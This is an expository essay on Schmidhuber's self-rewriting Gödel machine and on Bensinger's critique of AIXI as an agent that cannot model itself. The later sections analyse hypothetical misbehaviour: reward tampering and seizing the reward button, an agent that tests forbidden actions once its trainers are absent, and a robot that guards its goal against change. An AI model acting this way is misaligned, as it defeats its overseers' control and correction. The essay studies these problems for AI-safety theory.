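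Schmidhuber's storage diagram shows several levels of access. Programs that search for proofs can read the memory but can write only to a reserved area. A rewrite that meets the proof requirement can overwrite all the software, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms. Only the hardware can write to *time* and *x*.

### Six kinds of axiom

The proof searcher can prove statements about the machine's future only if its axioms describe the machine, the environment and the goal. Schmidhuber divides these axioms into six kinds.

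| Kind | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how the state changes from one step to the next | the pointer to the current instruction rises by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Reward | the cost of instructions and actions, and the value of inputs | total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | which inputs can follow which outputs | the environment follows some computable probability rule |
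| Uncertainty and strings | arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | the standard rules for expected values |
| Initial state | the contents of *s* at step 1 | bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | the goal | utility is the expected sum of rewards up to *T* |

Proofs combine axioms from several rows. A typical intermediate result might be that if certain bits now have certain values, then a given input pattern will have a probability above 0.998 at some step within the next 15,597.

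The environment axioms contain the designer's assumptions about the world, which can be weak or strong. The weakest on Schmidhuber's list allow any probability rule that is computable in the limit. A stronger choice is his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that take a long time to compute. The strongest describe an entirely predictable environment. Strong assumptions make useful proofs shorter but are more likely to be false.

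The initial-state axioms describe the software, and the software contains the axioms, so the axioms have to describe themselves. This seems to require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions, but Schmidhuber answers that a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

One way to write such a program is to store a quoted copy of its instructions next to the instructions themselves. The instructions print the copy twice, once without quotation marks and once with them. The output is the complete program, even though the quoted text does not contain a copy of itself. In the same way, a Gödel machine needs only a finite rule for reconstructing its initial state. When a proof needs the value of bits 7 to 9 at step 1, the machine uses the rule to compute those bits and produce the corresponding axiom.

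### Programs that write proofs

The searchers in HSEARCH and AIXI*tl* generate proofs directly. A Gödel machine's initial searcher instead generates proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. This helps because a short program can write a long proof, especially a repetitive one. Each technique starts with an empty proof and an empty scratch area, and has six special instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
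- *apply-rule* applies an inference rule, such as *modus ponens*, to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the machine stops the technique.
- *delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory.
- *set-switchprog* copies a program from the scratch area into a variable called *switchprog*, which holds the candidate rewrite.
- *state2theorem* turns an observation of the machine's own memory into a line of the proof.
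- *check* tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if so, carries out the rewrite.

No other instruction can write to the proof, so every line a technique adds either follows from the axioms or records an observation. The machine therefore does not need a separate procedure to verify finished proofs.

*State2theorem*, the unusual instruction on this list, lets the machine read parts of its current state and use them as premises. The axioms may not determine whether the lamp is lit, but the machine can read the bits of a camera image once it has arrived in *x*. It can also run a program and read the result, which is sometimes faster than deducing the result from the code.

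Each observation needs a time label because memory changes. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine uses the 5,555 steps in between to check that the bits are readable and to read the clock.

Some bits cannot be read this way. The pointer to the current instruction, for example, changes many times while the reading routine runs. *State2theorem* first checks whether the bits might change during the reading and, if so, adds nothing to the proof. The hardware could help by regularly copying fast-changing values to a reserved area. The machine can also sometimes deduce such a value by analyzing the running code.

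### The target theorem

A variable called *switchbit*, a single bit that starts at 0, determines whether *switchprog* will run. The target theorem compares the two possible values of this bit at a future step t₁:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The left side is the machine's utility if it runs *switchprog* at t₁. The right side is its utility if it keeps running *p* unchanged, which includes searching for other rewrites.

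The theorem has to refer to a future step because checking and switching take time. Suppose a technique finishes a proof about step 20,000 and calls *check* at step 19,000. *Check* then does the following:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It tests whether there is enough time to set *switchbit* before step 20,000. If not, it stops, and the proof has come too late.
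3. It sets *switchbit* to 1 and waits until step 20,000 has passed.
4. It hands control to *switchprog*.

*Switchprog* cannot start in any other way. When it runs, it may change one number in *p* or replace the entire software.

A proof of the target theorem only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without working out how much it will increase utility.

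### The initial search

Schmidhuber calls the initial search method BIOPS, for bias-optimal proof search. It applies Levin's universal search to proof techniques. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a technique *w* gets the probability

P(w) = K^(−number of instructions in w)

In phase *i*, BIOPS runs every technique *w* whose probability P(*w*) is at least 2^(−*i*) for up to 2^*i* · P(*w*) steps. After each run, it erases the technique's temporary results.

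Suppose a language has eight instructions, and a technique made of five of them proves a target theorem in 1,000 steps. The technique's probability is 8^(−5), or 2^(−15), so in phase 25 it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps, which is enough. The probabilities of all techniques add up to at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^i steps, and the first 25 phases together take at most about 67 million, not counting the erasing. For a technique of 20 instructions with the same running time, the limit is about 2.4 · 10^21 steps, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps per second up to 75,000 years.

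BIOPS is asymptotically optimal in the same limited sense as Levin's search. The constant factor is on the order of 1/P(w), so it is over 10^18 for the technique with 20 instructions. BIOPS differs from an ordinary Levin search in that the same technique may produce different proofs at different times, because it can read inputs that have arrived in the meantime.

If the first successful rewrite leaves *p* intact and returns control to it, BIOPS can use another of Schmidhuber's methods, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), to speed up later searches. OOPS keeps each successful technique in a form that later techniques can read, copy, edit or call, but not overwrite. It spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recent success and the other half on techniques that start from scratch. A technique can also change the probabilities of its own possible continuations, so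 the search method can improve with experience.

Schmidhuber uses a measure called bias-optimality to limit how much this reuse can slow the search. If a technique has a probability of 1/1,000 and needs 1,000 steps, a bias-optimal search finds it within a million steps. OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, so it may take up to eight million. If earlier techniques are useless for the new task, they therefore slow the machine by at most a modest factor.

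### The Global Optimality Theorem

A machine that takes the first improvement it can prove might seem likely to get stuck, as a climber who only ever goes uphill may end up on a minor peak. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is his answer to this worry. According to the theorem, whenever the machine starts a *switchprog* after proving a target theorem, the utility of starting it is higher than the utility of waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one. The proof has four steps:

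1. The machine starts *switchprog* only if it has proved the target theorem.
2. The right side of the target theorem is the utility of leaving *p* unchanged at t₁.
3. An unchanged *p* goes on searching. Its utility therefore already includes every *switchprog* it might find and run later, together with the time the search would take and all the consequences.
4. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and a system that proves only true statements could not have proved it.

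Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent. This is not quite enough for step 4, because an axiom that misdescribes the environment can lead to a false target theorem without any contradiction. Consistency is enough if the axioms could also decide the comparison by a finite calculation, because a false target theorem would then contradict the result. In general, the argument needs soundness, at least for target theorems.

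The same reasoning applies to later rewrites. If the present rewrite would install a worse proof searcher that later damages the machine, that damage lowers the left side of the target theorem. Schmidhuber therefore says that a single proof covers all levels of self-improvement, including improvements to the way the machine improves itself. Such a statement is hard to prove because the machine has to reason about a successor that will act on proofs of its own, which raises the Löbian obstacle.

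The target theorem compares making one rewrite with waiting. It is easy to misread as a claim about the best possible rewrite. LessWrong's wiki entry on the Gödel machine, for example, describes the condition as a proof that no other rewrite can be proved more useful in a reasonable amount of time.

Suppose 800 million steps remain and the problem solver is earning nothing. Rewrite A would earn 0.9 per step from now on. Rewrite B would earn 1 per step, but the searcher would need another 200 million steps to find it and prove its value. Switching to A now would earn 720 million, and waiting for B would earn 600 million. The target theorem for A is therefore true, even though B is a better program and the machine could eventually prove that B is better.

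If B were only 50 million steps away, waiting would yield 750 million, and the target theorem for A would be false. A version of A that kept the proof searcher running could do better than either plan, earning 45 million while searching and 750 million afterward, assuming the search did not slow it down.

Because the Gödel machine compares a change with the results of its own future search, a poor proof searcher makes the condition easier to meet. If the initial searcher would never find anything else, waiting yields only the utility of the unchanged problem solver, so even a tiny improvement is better than waiting and is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

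The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. It applies only after the machine has found a proof, and it sets no limit on how long the search may take. If no improvement is provable, the theorem holds trivially and the machine keeps its initial solver permanently.

Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version in which the target theorem has ≥ in place of >. The machine may then rewrite itself as soon as it can prove that switching is at least as good as waiting. This makes proofs easier to find, but it also allows changes that have no effect on utility.

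### The lever example in numbers

Schmidhuber's lever example shows how one short proof can cover all later rewrites. In the example, the machine runs for one billion steps and starts with AIXI*tl* as its problem solver. The set-up phase of AIXI*tl* takes longer than that and yields no reward, so without a rewrite the machine would end with a total reward of 0.

Suppose the axioms imply that continuous pressing earns 1 per step and that no step can earn more than 1. After some search, a technique writes a *switchprog* that replaces the software with a loop that presses the lever. Installing the loop takes 100 steps, and t₁ is step 200 million.

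- If the machine switches, it loses 100 of the remaining 800 million steps and earns 799,999,900.
- If it does not switch, the problem solver continues its set-up phase. Suppose the machine can prove from its own code that the searcher needs at least another 1,000 steps before it can start a different *switchprog*. The machine then earns nothing during those steps and at most 1 in each later step, so its total is at most 799,999,000.

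The first total is higher by at least 900, which proves the target theorem. The proof requires only the maximum reward per step and the minimum delay, not an analysis of the other rewrites the searcher might find.

The example depends on that maximum. If the axioms allowed rewards of up to 2 per step, the same argument would only cap the value of waiting at about 1.6 billion, and the proof would fail. The machine would also have to prove that its searcher would not soon find a way to earn more than 1 per step. In most realistic tasks nobody knows the best achievable reward, so the machine would have to prove an upper limit on what its own future searches can achieve, which is much harder than proving that a rewrite improves on the current problem solver.

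### What a rewrite can change

A rewrite can be small, such as shifting computing time from the proof searcher to the problem solver or changing the order in which the searcher tries its techniques. A rewrite can also make the problem solver carry out experiments, if the machine can prove that exploration is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be the easiest to justify. In one of his examples, which uses the relaxed target theorem, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to optimize its route, but it can prove that it should leave now. It can work out the rest on the way.

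Larger changes are possible too:

- The machine may add proved theorems to its axioms, so that later proofs can start from them.
- It may delete its proof searcher. In the lever example the searcher has no further use once the loop is running.
- It may build better hardware. A machine with a life of 100 years could spend the first 10 on faster computers. If it earned nothing in those years, its later rate of reward would have to be more than 11% higher to make up for them.
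- It may change its utility function, but only if the change leads to higher utility by the old function.

The last condition is Schmidhuber's protection against a machine that redefines success. Suppose a *switchprog* would install a new utility function that assigns huge rewards to doing nothing. The target theorem still evaluates both switching and not switching with the present function, under which a machine that does nothing earns little. This protects the utility formula but not the rewards it adds up. If the machine could prove that tampering with its reward input would produce a higher sum, the target theorem would support tampering.

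### Comparison with HSEARCH and AIXI*tl*

In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), Schmidhuber lists four differences between the Gödel machine and Hutter's two methods.

1. A Gödel machine can remove the huge constant factors that HSEARCH and AIXI*tl* are stuck with, if it can prove that the removal pays.
2. Hutter's optimality proofs depend on how a fixed program divides its computing time. The Global Optimality Theorem depends on the absence of any fixed software.
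3. HSEARCH looks for programs that provably give the right output for every input, even if the user needs the output for only one. A Gödel machine has to prove only what matters for its utility.
4. HSEARCH cannot maximize reward. AIXI*tl* can, but only for expected reward and a class of environments that a program can enumerate. A Gödel machine accepts any utility function that its designer can formalize.

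The first difference is the most important, but Schmidhuber states it as a possibility. Nothing in principle prevents a Gödel machine from removing the constants, but no theorem shows that it will do so within its lifetime. Its initial searcher also has large constants, as the example with 20 instructions shows, and they apply in full until the first useful rewrite. Hutter's result for HSEARCH is weaker in that the constants are permanent, but stronger in that it gives a definite upper limit on the running time for every problem.

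Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, suggest using HSEARCH as the Gödel machine's initial program for well-defined problems. The machine would then be asymptotically optimal from the start, even if it never found a rewrite.

### Gödel, Rice and Blum

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine may miss some improvements because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem means it cannot prove their value. Because its time and memory are limited, it will also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long to find or store.

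Rice's theorem appears to be a more serious problem. It implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial property of input–output behavior, such as ever printing a 1. On an extreme reading, a Gödel machine could prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. A property that no program can decide in general may also be easy to prove in a particular case, such as that a loop which counts to ten will stop.

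Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A Gödel machine that had to compute one of these functions would always have a further improvement to look for, but it might not be able to prove that the improvement was worth making.

Schmidhuber's general reply is that people face the same limits. This is convincing for proofs, since a mathematician cannot derive more from a set of axioms than a machine with enough time can. It is less convincing for decisions, because engineers regularly adopt a change that did well in tests without proving that it will raise performance over the system's whole life. A Gödel machine may use test results as evidence, but it still has to prove that switching has the higher expected utility given this evidence.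 Whether it can prove this depends on its axioms about uncertainty. Schmidhuber notes that people seem to handle uncertainty with a system quite different from standard logic and probability theory.

Critics also objected that the theorem provers of the time needed human help at crucial points. Schmidhuber answered that important proofs already relied on automated search, as in the four color theorem, and that existing provers did not use his proof techniques. He ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add to the initial axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them.

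### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found three difficulties in the original specification. Its utility function sums rewards over time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem contains *switchbit* but not the *switchprog* that this bit controls. Schmidhuber had also not specified how the state should encode the environment, the probabilities, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

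Their solution uses continuations, a standard tool in programming languages such as Scheme. A continuation is a representation of what a program has still to do. For the robot with the lamp, it might be: read the image, then press the lever if the lamp is lit and wait otherwise. Utility becomes a function of a state *s* and a continuation *c*:

u(s, c) = expected reward in s + expected u(s′, c′)

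Here s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The calculation ends when no instructions remain, so the formula no longer needs a lifetime *T*. The new target theorem names the rewrite directly:

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {carry on as usual})

Both sides use the reward function of the machine doing the evaluating, even when the state under evaluation contains a different one. Otherwise a rewrite could score well just by changing the reward function. The model of the environment, however, comes from the state under evaluation, because the machine may have learned more by then.

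Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to search for a proof of this inequality. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one of them matches, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate change to its code, such as a standard technique for speeding up compiled code. It then copies its own state into a sandbox and simulates running with and without the change until it can tell which is better or the time for switching has passed. Simulating the machine's whole remaining lifetime would take too long, so this method needs shortcuts that settle the comparison early.

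By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for a new language whose programs can inspect and change themselves. They planned to use this language to write the solver, the searcher and the scheduler that divides time between the two, and said they were still working on a full Gödel machine. They noted that ordinary Scheme could provide the same access through interpreters that run inside other interpreters, but less efficiently. Eventually they wanted to build a version in assembly language, which could improve compiled programs directly but would need axioms for the processor's entire instruction set.

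Steunebrink and Schmidhuber say that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the computing time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. After the first rewrite, the result depends on the axioms and the utility function. They also warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine toward a poor program.

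They returned to the subject in a chapter of a 2012 book. In the book's *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel describe the design as a formal model that is theoretically optimal under certain assumptions.

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview that gives a later account of the project. By October 2013 Steunebrink had a working system called Sleight, which translates Scheme programs into code for a virtual machine. A program in Sleight can read and change its own code, variables and list of unfinished procedure calls while it runs. It can disable itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows interruptions between them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself.

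Sleight gives a Gödel machine the access it needs to its own code, but not the proofs it needs. Steunebrink was still trying to describe the exact effect of each instruction within a program that runs on the system. This description corresponds to the hardware axioms, without which the machine cannot prove anything about its own behavior. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle and wondered how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally assume that the data they reason about stays the same, whereas a Gödel machine reasons about running code that includes the prover.

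Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not too optimistic about starting a Gödel machine and waiting for it to improve itself. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with such systems, testing and correcting them much as parents and schools do with children. He was therefore also working on AERA, an architecture meant to grow from a small initial program under this kind of supervision.

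## What a naturalistic design is, and the case against AIXI

A Gödel machine's axioms describe its own hardware and software, but AIXI's formula doesn't describe the computer that evaluates it. In *Bridge Collapse*, an essay on the website LessWrong, Bensinger (2014) argued that an agent like AIXI will misjudge whatever happens to its own machinery, and sketched a naturalistic alternative.

### What a naturalistic design asks for

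A naturalistic agent represents itself, its reasoning and its goals as parts or properties of one physical world. Its hypotheses must therefore describe a world that contains it, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are programs that exchange symbols with AIXI. For the robot with the lamp and the lever, a naturalistic hypothesis would describe the whole room, including the computer that chooses the robot's actions. The same physical laws would apply to the lamp and the computer.

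A description of the room in terms of atoms and voltages does not by itself predict the robot's percepts, because its data are images. The robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, a rule that matches physical states of the world to the agent's experience, which for a robot just means the data available to its program. One such rule might be that the robot observes a lit lamp whenever a certain wire in its camera cable carries more than 2 volts. The robot can then predict that if someone cuts the wire, it will see a dark lamp even though the lamp is still on. According to *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should also cover the physical states that go with no data at all, such as the robot's computer having melted.

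AIXI has a single bridge rule and cannot revise it: AIXI perceives whatever the environment program prints.

A naturalistic agent also needs goals about the world, not only about its inputs, and a model of its own workings that can guide changes to them. Bensinger imagines a robot named Cai that lives in a grid of colored tiles, is itself made of tiles, and wants as many tiles as possible to be grey. Cai may learn that its actions depend on a sensor on its left side and on a group of tiles that encodes its goal. It can then work out that damage to either would leave fewer grey tiles. Cai will protect both, and refuse a pill that would change its goal, even if no programmer listed these dangers in advance.

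Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. A solution should also avoid the opposite mistake of erasing the line between data and world, which Bensinger illustrates with TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. Its programmers had represented falling as gravity moving a character, as though gravity were a character too. When Henry Ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river as well. Henry had a friend nearby to rescue him, but gravity had no friends and could not swim, so it drowned in the program's story.

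Bensinger did not have an algorithm for naturalized induction. He suggested a prior that favors simple, lawful worlds combined with simple bridge hypotheses, but said that even stating precisely how bridge hypotheses should work was an open problem. *Embedded Agency* also asks whether this is the right structure, since each hypothesis describes the world as if from outside, and we don't imagine a baby learning that way. The case against AIXI therefore compares an exact definition with an informal list of requirements.

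### A comparison with Eurisko

In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, Adele_L suggested that a Cartesian AI might be safer because it would be slow to improve itself and might wreck its own computer, like a fuse blowing, if it tried to seize nearby computing power. Bensinger replied that Cartesian designs would probably never become working general intelligence. He thought the danger was that they would distract the people who cared about transparent designs with stable goals, while somebody else's messier project succeeded.

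Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose arguments Bensinger was largely presenting, replied that Schmidhuber and Hutter were trying to build a "clean Cartesian AI". He thought they were much closer to describing a clean naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power than Eurisko was to AIXI. Eurisko was Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky worried that programs like Eurisko modify themselves in an ad hoc way, so nobody can specify any property that will survive the changes. But he also held that AIXI fails as a conceptual foundation because of a fault in Solomonoff induction itself. He considered this problem central to stable self-modification, which depends on a system's model of how it works.

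The comparison isn't based on a scale, so one can't strictly check it. It does separate Yudkowsky's objection from the easily confused complaint that AIXI is incomputable, since he was granting the designer unlimited computing power. It is less clear whether "Cartesian" fits Schmidhuber's work. Another commenter in the same discussion, V_V, thought that a Gödel machine could perhaps represent itself as part of its environment.

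### The argument against AIXI

A month after his first essay, Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, set out the case in a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Together the two essays give the following argument:

1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. It can represent contact between AIXI and the world only as an exchange of symbols.
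2. A physical computer has other kinds of contact with the world. Heat can corrupt its memory, a person can edit its code and a volcano can destroy it, and none of these effects has to pass through its sensors.
3. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose every future action by the same rule, using its complete history. This assumption is not part of any hypothesis, so no evidence can count against it.
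4. AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, because no program settles on its actions even in the limit, as Leike and Hutter later proved. The programs that AIXI*tl* runs are too small and too slow to simulate AIXI*tl*.
5. More data will therefore not lead either agent to conclude that the computer in the room is the agent itself, and it will make bad decisions about that computer.

Xia's first defense is that engineers could supply the missing data by mounting a scanner over AIXI*tl*'s transistors and feeding the readings into its percepts, so that it learns how its hardware behaves. Bensinger replies that AIXI*tl* could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still plan as though its future actions will depend on an intact memory, because this assumption is built into the formula.

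He names three symptoms of the underlying fault: the agent treats itself as immortal, values only its own inputs, and places no value on improving itself. Some of these symptoms support the argument better than others.

### The anvil

Suppose that AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful computer inside a robot, and that people reward the robot for scientific discoveries. AIXI has never seen anything heavy hit that computer, so it drops an anvil on the computer to find out what will happen.

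AIXI would not necessarily do this, but Bensinger claims that it lacks the right reason to refrain, because it expects another percept whatever it does. If AIXI has mostly seen the laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If its camera lens has sometimes been dirty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way. It might even expect to lift heavier objects without a clumsy robot arm.

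A natural repair is to include programs that halt. Bensinger objects that adding a halting rule that has never applied makes a program longer. If the rule takes 20 bits, the halting version has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it. The robot's history cannot offset this difference, because its percepts have never stopped.

The commenter Cyan thought that the comparison of lengths should have the opposite result. If AIXI's best hypothesis is a program that simulates the whole room, including the robot's computer, then the falling anvil destroys the simulated computer too. To keep printing normal images, the program would need an extra rule exempting this one machine from the laws of physics. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every hypothesis with any weight already treats that machine as special, since the hypothesis has to specify which part of the simulated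 world supplies AIXI's percepts.

Neither of them proved which program is shortest, and the answer depends on how the program reads the percepts out of its simulation. If it prints whatever is at a certain place in the computer's memory, it will print garbage after the impact, so AIXI will predict worthless percepts. If it searches for a working camera, it may search forever and print nothing, in which case AIXI will predict no percepts. Either prediction could be enough to make AIXI leave the anvil alone. V_V made the related point that a Cartesian agent can understand "destroys me" as "permanently ruins my ability to earn reward".

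### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mixture already loses some probability to programs that stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies:

probability of death at step t = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, a), summed over all possible percepts e

Here ν is the environment, or AIXI's mixture of environments, and *a* is the action the agent has just taken. If the possible next percepts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at this step. Without a percept, the agent has no complete history to act on, so it takes no further actions.

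Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar model, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. A given policy has the same value in both models. So an agent that uses such probabilities behaves as though being dead earned a reward of exactly 0 per step, although no designer chose that number.

The reward scale then matters in an unusual way. Suppose the robot is standing at the edge of a cliff with ten time steps left. If it stays, it earns a reward of 0.3 per step, and if it jumps, its percepts end at once.

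| Rewards | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3 | 0 | stay |
| all lowered by 1, with death as missing probability | −7 | 0 | jump |
| all lowered by 1, with death as an explicit state | −7 | −10 | stay |

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, as the last row shows. In the middle row, the value of death stays at 0 while all other values fall, so death changes from the worst outcome to the best. More generally, an agent that knows the true environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

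Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety device based on this result. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable design problem.

### What survival teaches

AIXI does not know the true environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe environment gains weight relative to the risky one.

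Suppose the two environments start with equal weight and the true risk of dying is 10% per step. After 10 steps, the risky environment has 0.9^10, or about 0.35, times the weight of its twin, so AIXI gives it a probability of 26% and estimates a 2.6% risk of dying at the next step. After 50 steps the estimate is about 0.05%, though the true risk is still 10%. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. For AIXI with the Solomonoff prior, the estimate goes to zero along the history it experiences, however dangerous the environment is.

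This is not the same as concluding that nothing could kill it. Suppose standing still is safe, and AIXI considers two environments, one where jumping off a cliff is fatal and one where it is harmless. If AIXI never jumps, it sees the same percepts in both, so their relative weights never change and it continues to consider the jump as dangerous as it did at the start.

These results only partly support the case against AIXI. AIXI's mixture gives death some probability, so Bensinger's dialogue goes too far in presenting death as the one outcome that AIXI will always treat as impossible. But that probability comes from the prior, and surviving dangers only lowers it. People have the same difficulty learning from their own survival, but they can also learn from watching others die.

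Bensinger thinks this is where AIXI falls short. A person can see what injuries and drugs do to other people and apply the lesson to himself. AIXI can model a human brain as well as anyone, but it has no reason to class itself with the brains it observes. A commenter, matheist, questioned this by asking about two identical agents that meet. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that destroying one twin never ends the other's percepts, and that an AIXI*tl* cannot hold a full model of its twin. Matheist then strengthened the objection by imagining several AIXI*tl* robots in a room with mirrors and cables, so that they can read one another's percepts. An anvil falls on one, and the others find only garbage in its data. A robot that has noticed how alike they all are should then avoid anvils. But cromulented's second point still applies, since none of these robots can fully model the others.

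Itaibn0's version seems harder to answer. An AIXI agent runs on computers in several cities that share their data. When it loses one computer, it finds that it can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, a short program that predicts the data should also predict that losing the last computer will leave the agent unable to see or act anywhere. The agent can learn this without recognizing any computer as itself. The method requires spare computers, so a robot with only one cannot learn this way.

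### Danger taught by reward

Xia's simpler remedy is to have trainers control the reward with a button and lower it a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so it should soon learn to avoid dangers it has not yet encountered.

According to Bensinger, AIXI would learn to predict when its trainers press the punishment button. If they would fail to recognize some exotic danger, AIXI would expect no punishment for it. Small punishments would not rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and a good experimenter might want to check. To deter AIXI from checking, the threatened punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and fear of that punishment might govern everything it does. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so once alone,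 it could test the cliff edge and find that no punishment follows.

Punishment works even less well against changes to the agent's memory, since the agent may forget the punishment. AIXI's formula assumes a perfect record of the past. But *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can modify it.

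A commenter called Peterdjones thought Bensinger was demanding too much. Peterdjones argued that pain keeps most people from fatal stupidity even though it is an imperfect safeguard, and that an AIXI that destroys itself wastes money but does not threaten the world. Bensinger answered that such an agent would need constant supervision, so it could avoid only the dangers its supervisors understand. Both can be right, because Peterdjones was asking whether people could keep an AIXI-like robot running, while Bensinger was asking whether AIXI is the right ideal of reasoning.

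Cyan also doubted the ideal. He wrote that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by anvil-type mistakes if their parents had not watched them. V_V made the more general point that no learner can safely find out by trial which actions are irreversible. Researchers usually avoid the problem by studying environments in which every mistake is recoverable. V_V doubted that it has a general solution, and thought that any agent would need either supervision or a prior suited to its surroundings.

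Bensinger replied that errors caused by too little data differ from errors caused by a bad prior. A newborn may drop an anvil on itself because it has never seen what anvils do. He argued that AIXI could do so even after seeing many anvils fall, because its prior favors hypotheses in which its percepts continue. The distinction is fair, but it makes the objection depend on which programs are shortest, and that is unsettled. V_V's point also applies to a naturalistic agent, which would still need a prior that happened to predict the danger before its first fatal mistake.

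### A naturalist among the hypotheses

Any naturalistic reasoner that people could build would be a computer program, and AIXI considers all programs. Its mixture includes a simulation of a physicist who knows exactly what an anvil does to a computer. Xia concludes that AIXI must eventually do at least as well as any naturalistic reasoner, because AIXI always wins against programs in the limit.

The guarantee behind this claim concerns total prediction error. *Embedded Agency* explains that the hypotheses can be thought of as experts and their weights as the learner's trust in them. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any one expert by at most the negative logarithm of the expert's initial weight. AIXI's total loss may therefore exceed that of a million-bit naturalist program by up to a million bits. If AIXI gives a probability of one in a million to what actually follows the anvil's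 fall, the mistake adds only about 20 bits to its loss, so the guarantee does not rule out a single fatal error.

Bensinger makes a similar point without the numbers. A program gains weight only by predicting percepts better than its rivals. Until the anvil lands, the naturalist program makes the same predictions as simpler programs that predict the percepts will continue, so AIXI has no reason to prefer it while there is still time to avoid the anvil. The guarantee also covers only predictions. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of universal machine can keep AIXI from ever trying the actions that would correct its beliefs.

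V_V described a hypothesis that comes closer to representing an embodied agent. It is a program that ignores all of AIXI's actions after the next one and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If AIXI now drops an anvil on AGENT, the rewards stop, so under this hypothesis AIXI has an ordinary reason for caution. Because AIXI is incomputable, AGENT can only be a computable approximation of it. The program also needs extra bits to describe AGENT, which a program that just reads AIXI's actions does not need.

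Bensinger concedes that AIXI can represent all the ways the world could be. But he says it lacks hypotheses about its own place in the world, and the programs that would give it good advice probably have too little weight. The disagreement is then more about which hypotheses AIXI favors than about what it can represent.

### Caring about more than inputs

AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so a reward counts the same whether AIXI gets it by doing useful work or by seizing the button that delivers it. Bensinger shares Hutter's worry from 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent AIXI might seize control of its own reward. Doing so would be consistent with AIXI's goal of maximizing reward but disastrous for the people trying to use it.

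Several commenters pointed out that this symptom does not depend on the Cartesian picture. Adele_L asked why a Cartesian agent with a good model of the world could not try to fill that world with paperclips. Bensinger agreed that it could, and mentioned that Alex Mennen had already designed a variant of AIXI with preferences about its environment.

He still worried about how such an agent would behave. If it edited its camera to show paperclips, it might not realize that it was only changing its own input, and might believe the camera was a magical device that creates billions of real paperclips. He admitted that he did not understand the errors of Cartesian agents well enough to predict them, which is a reason to treat this example as a guess.

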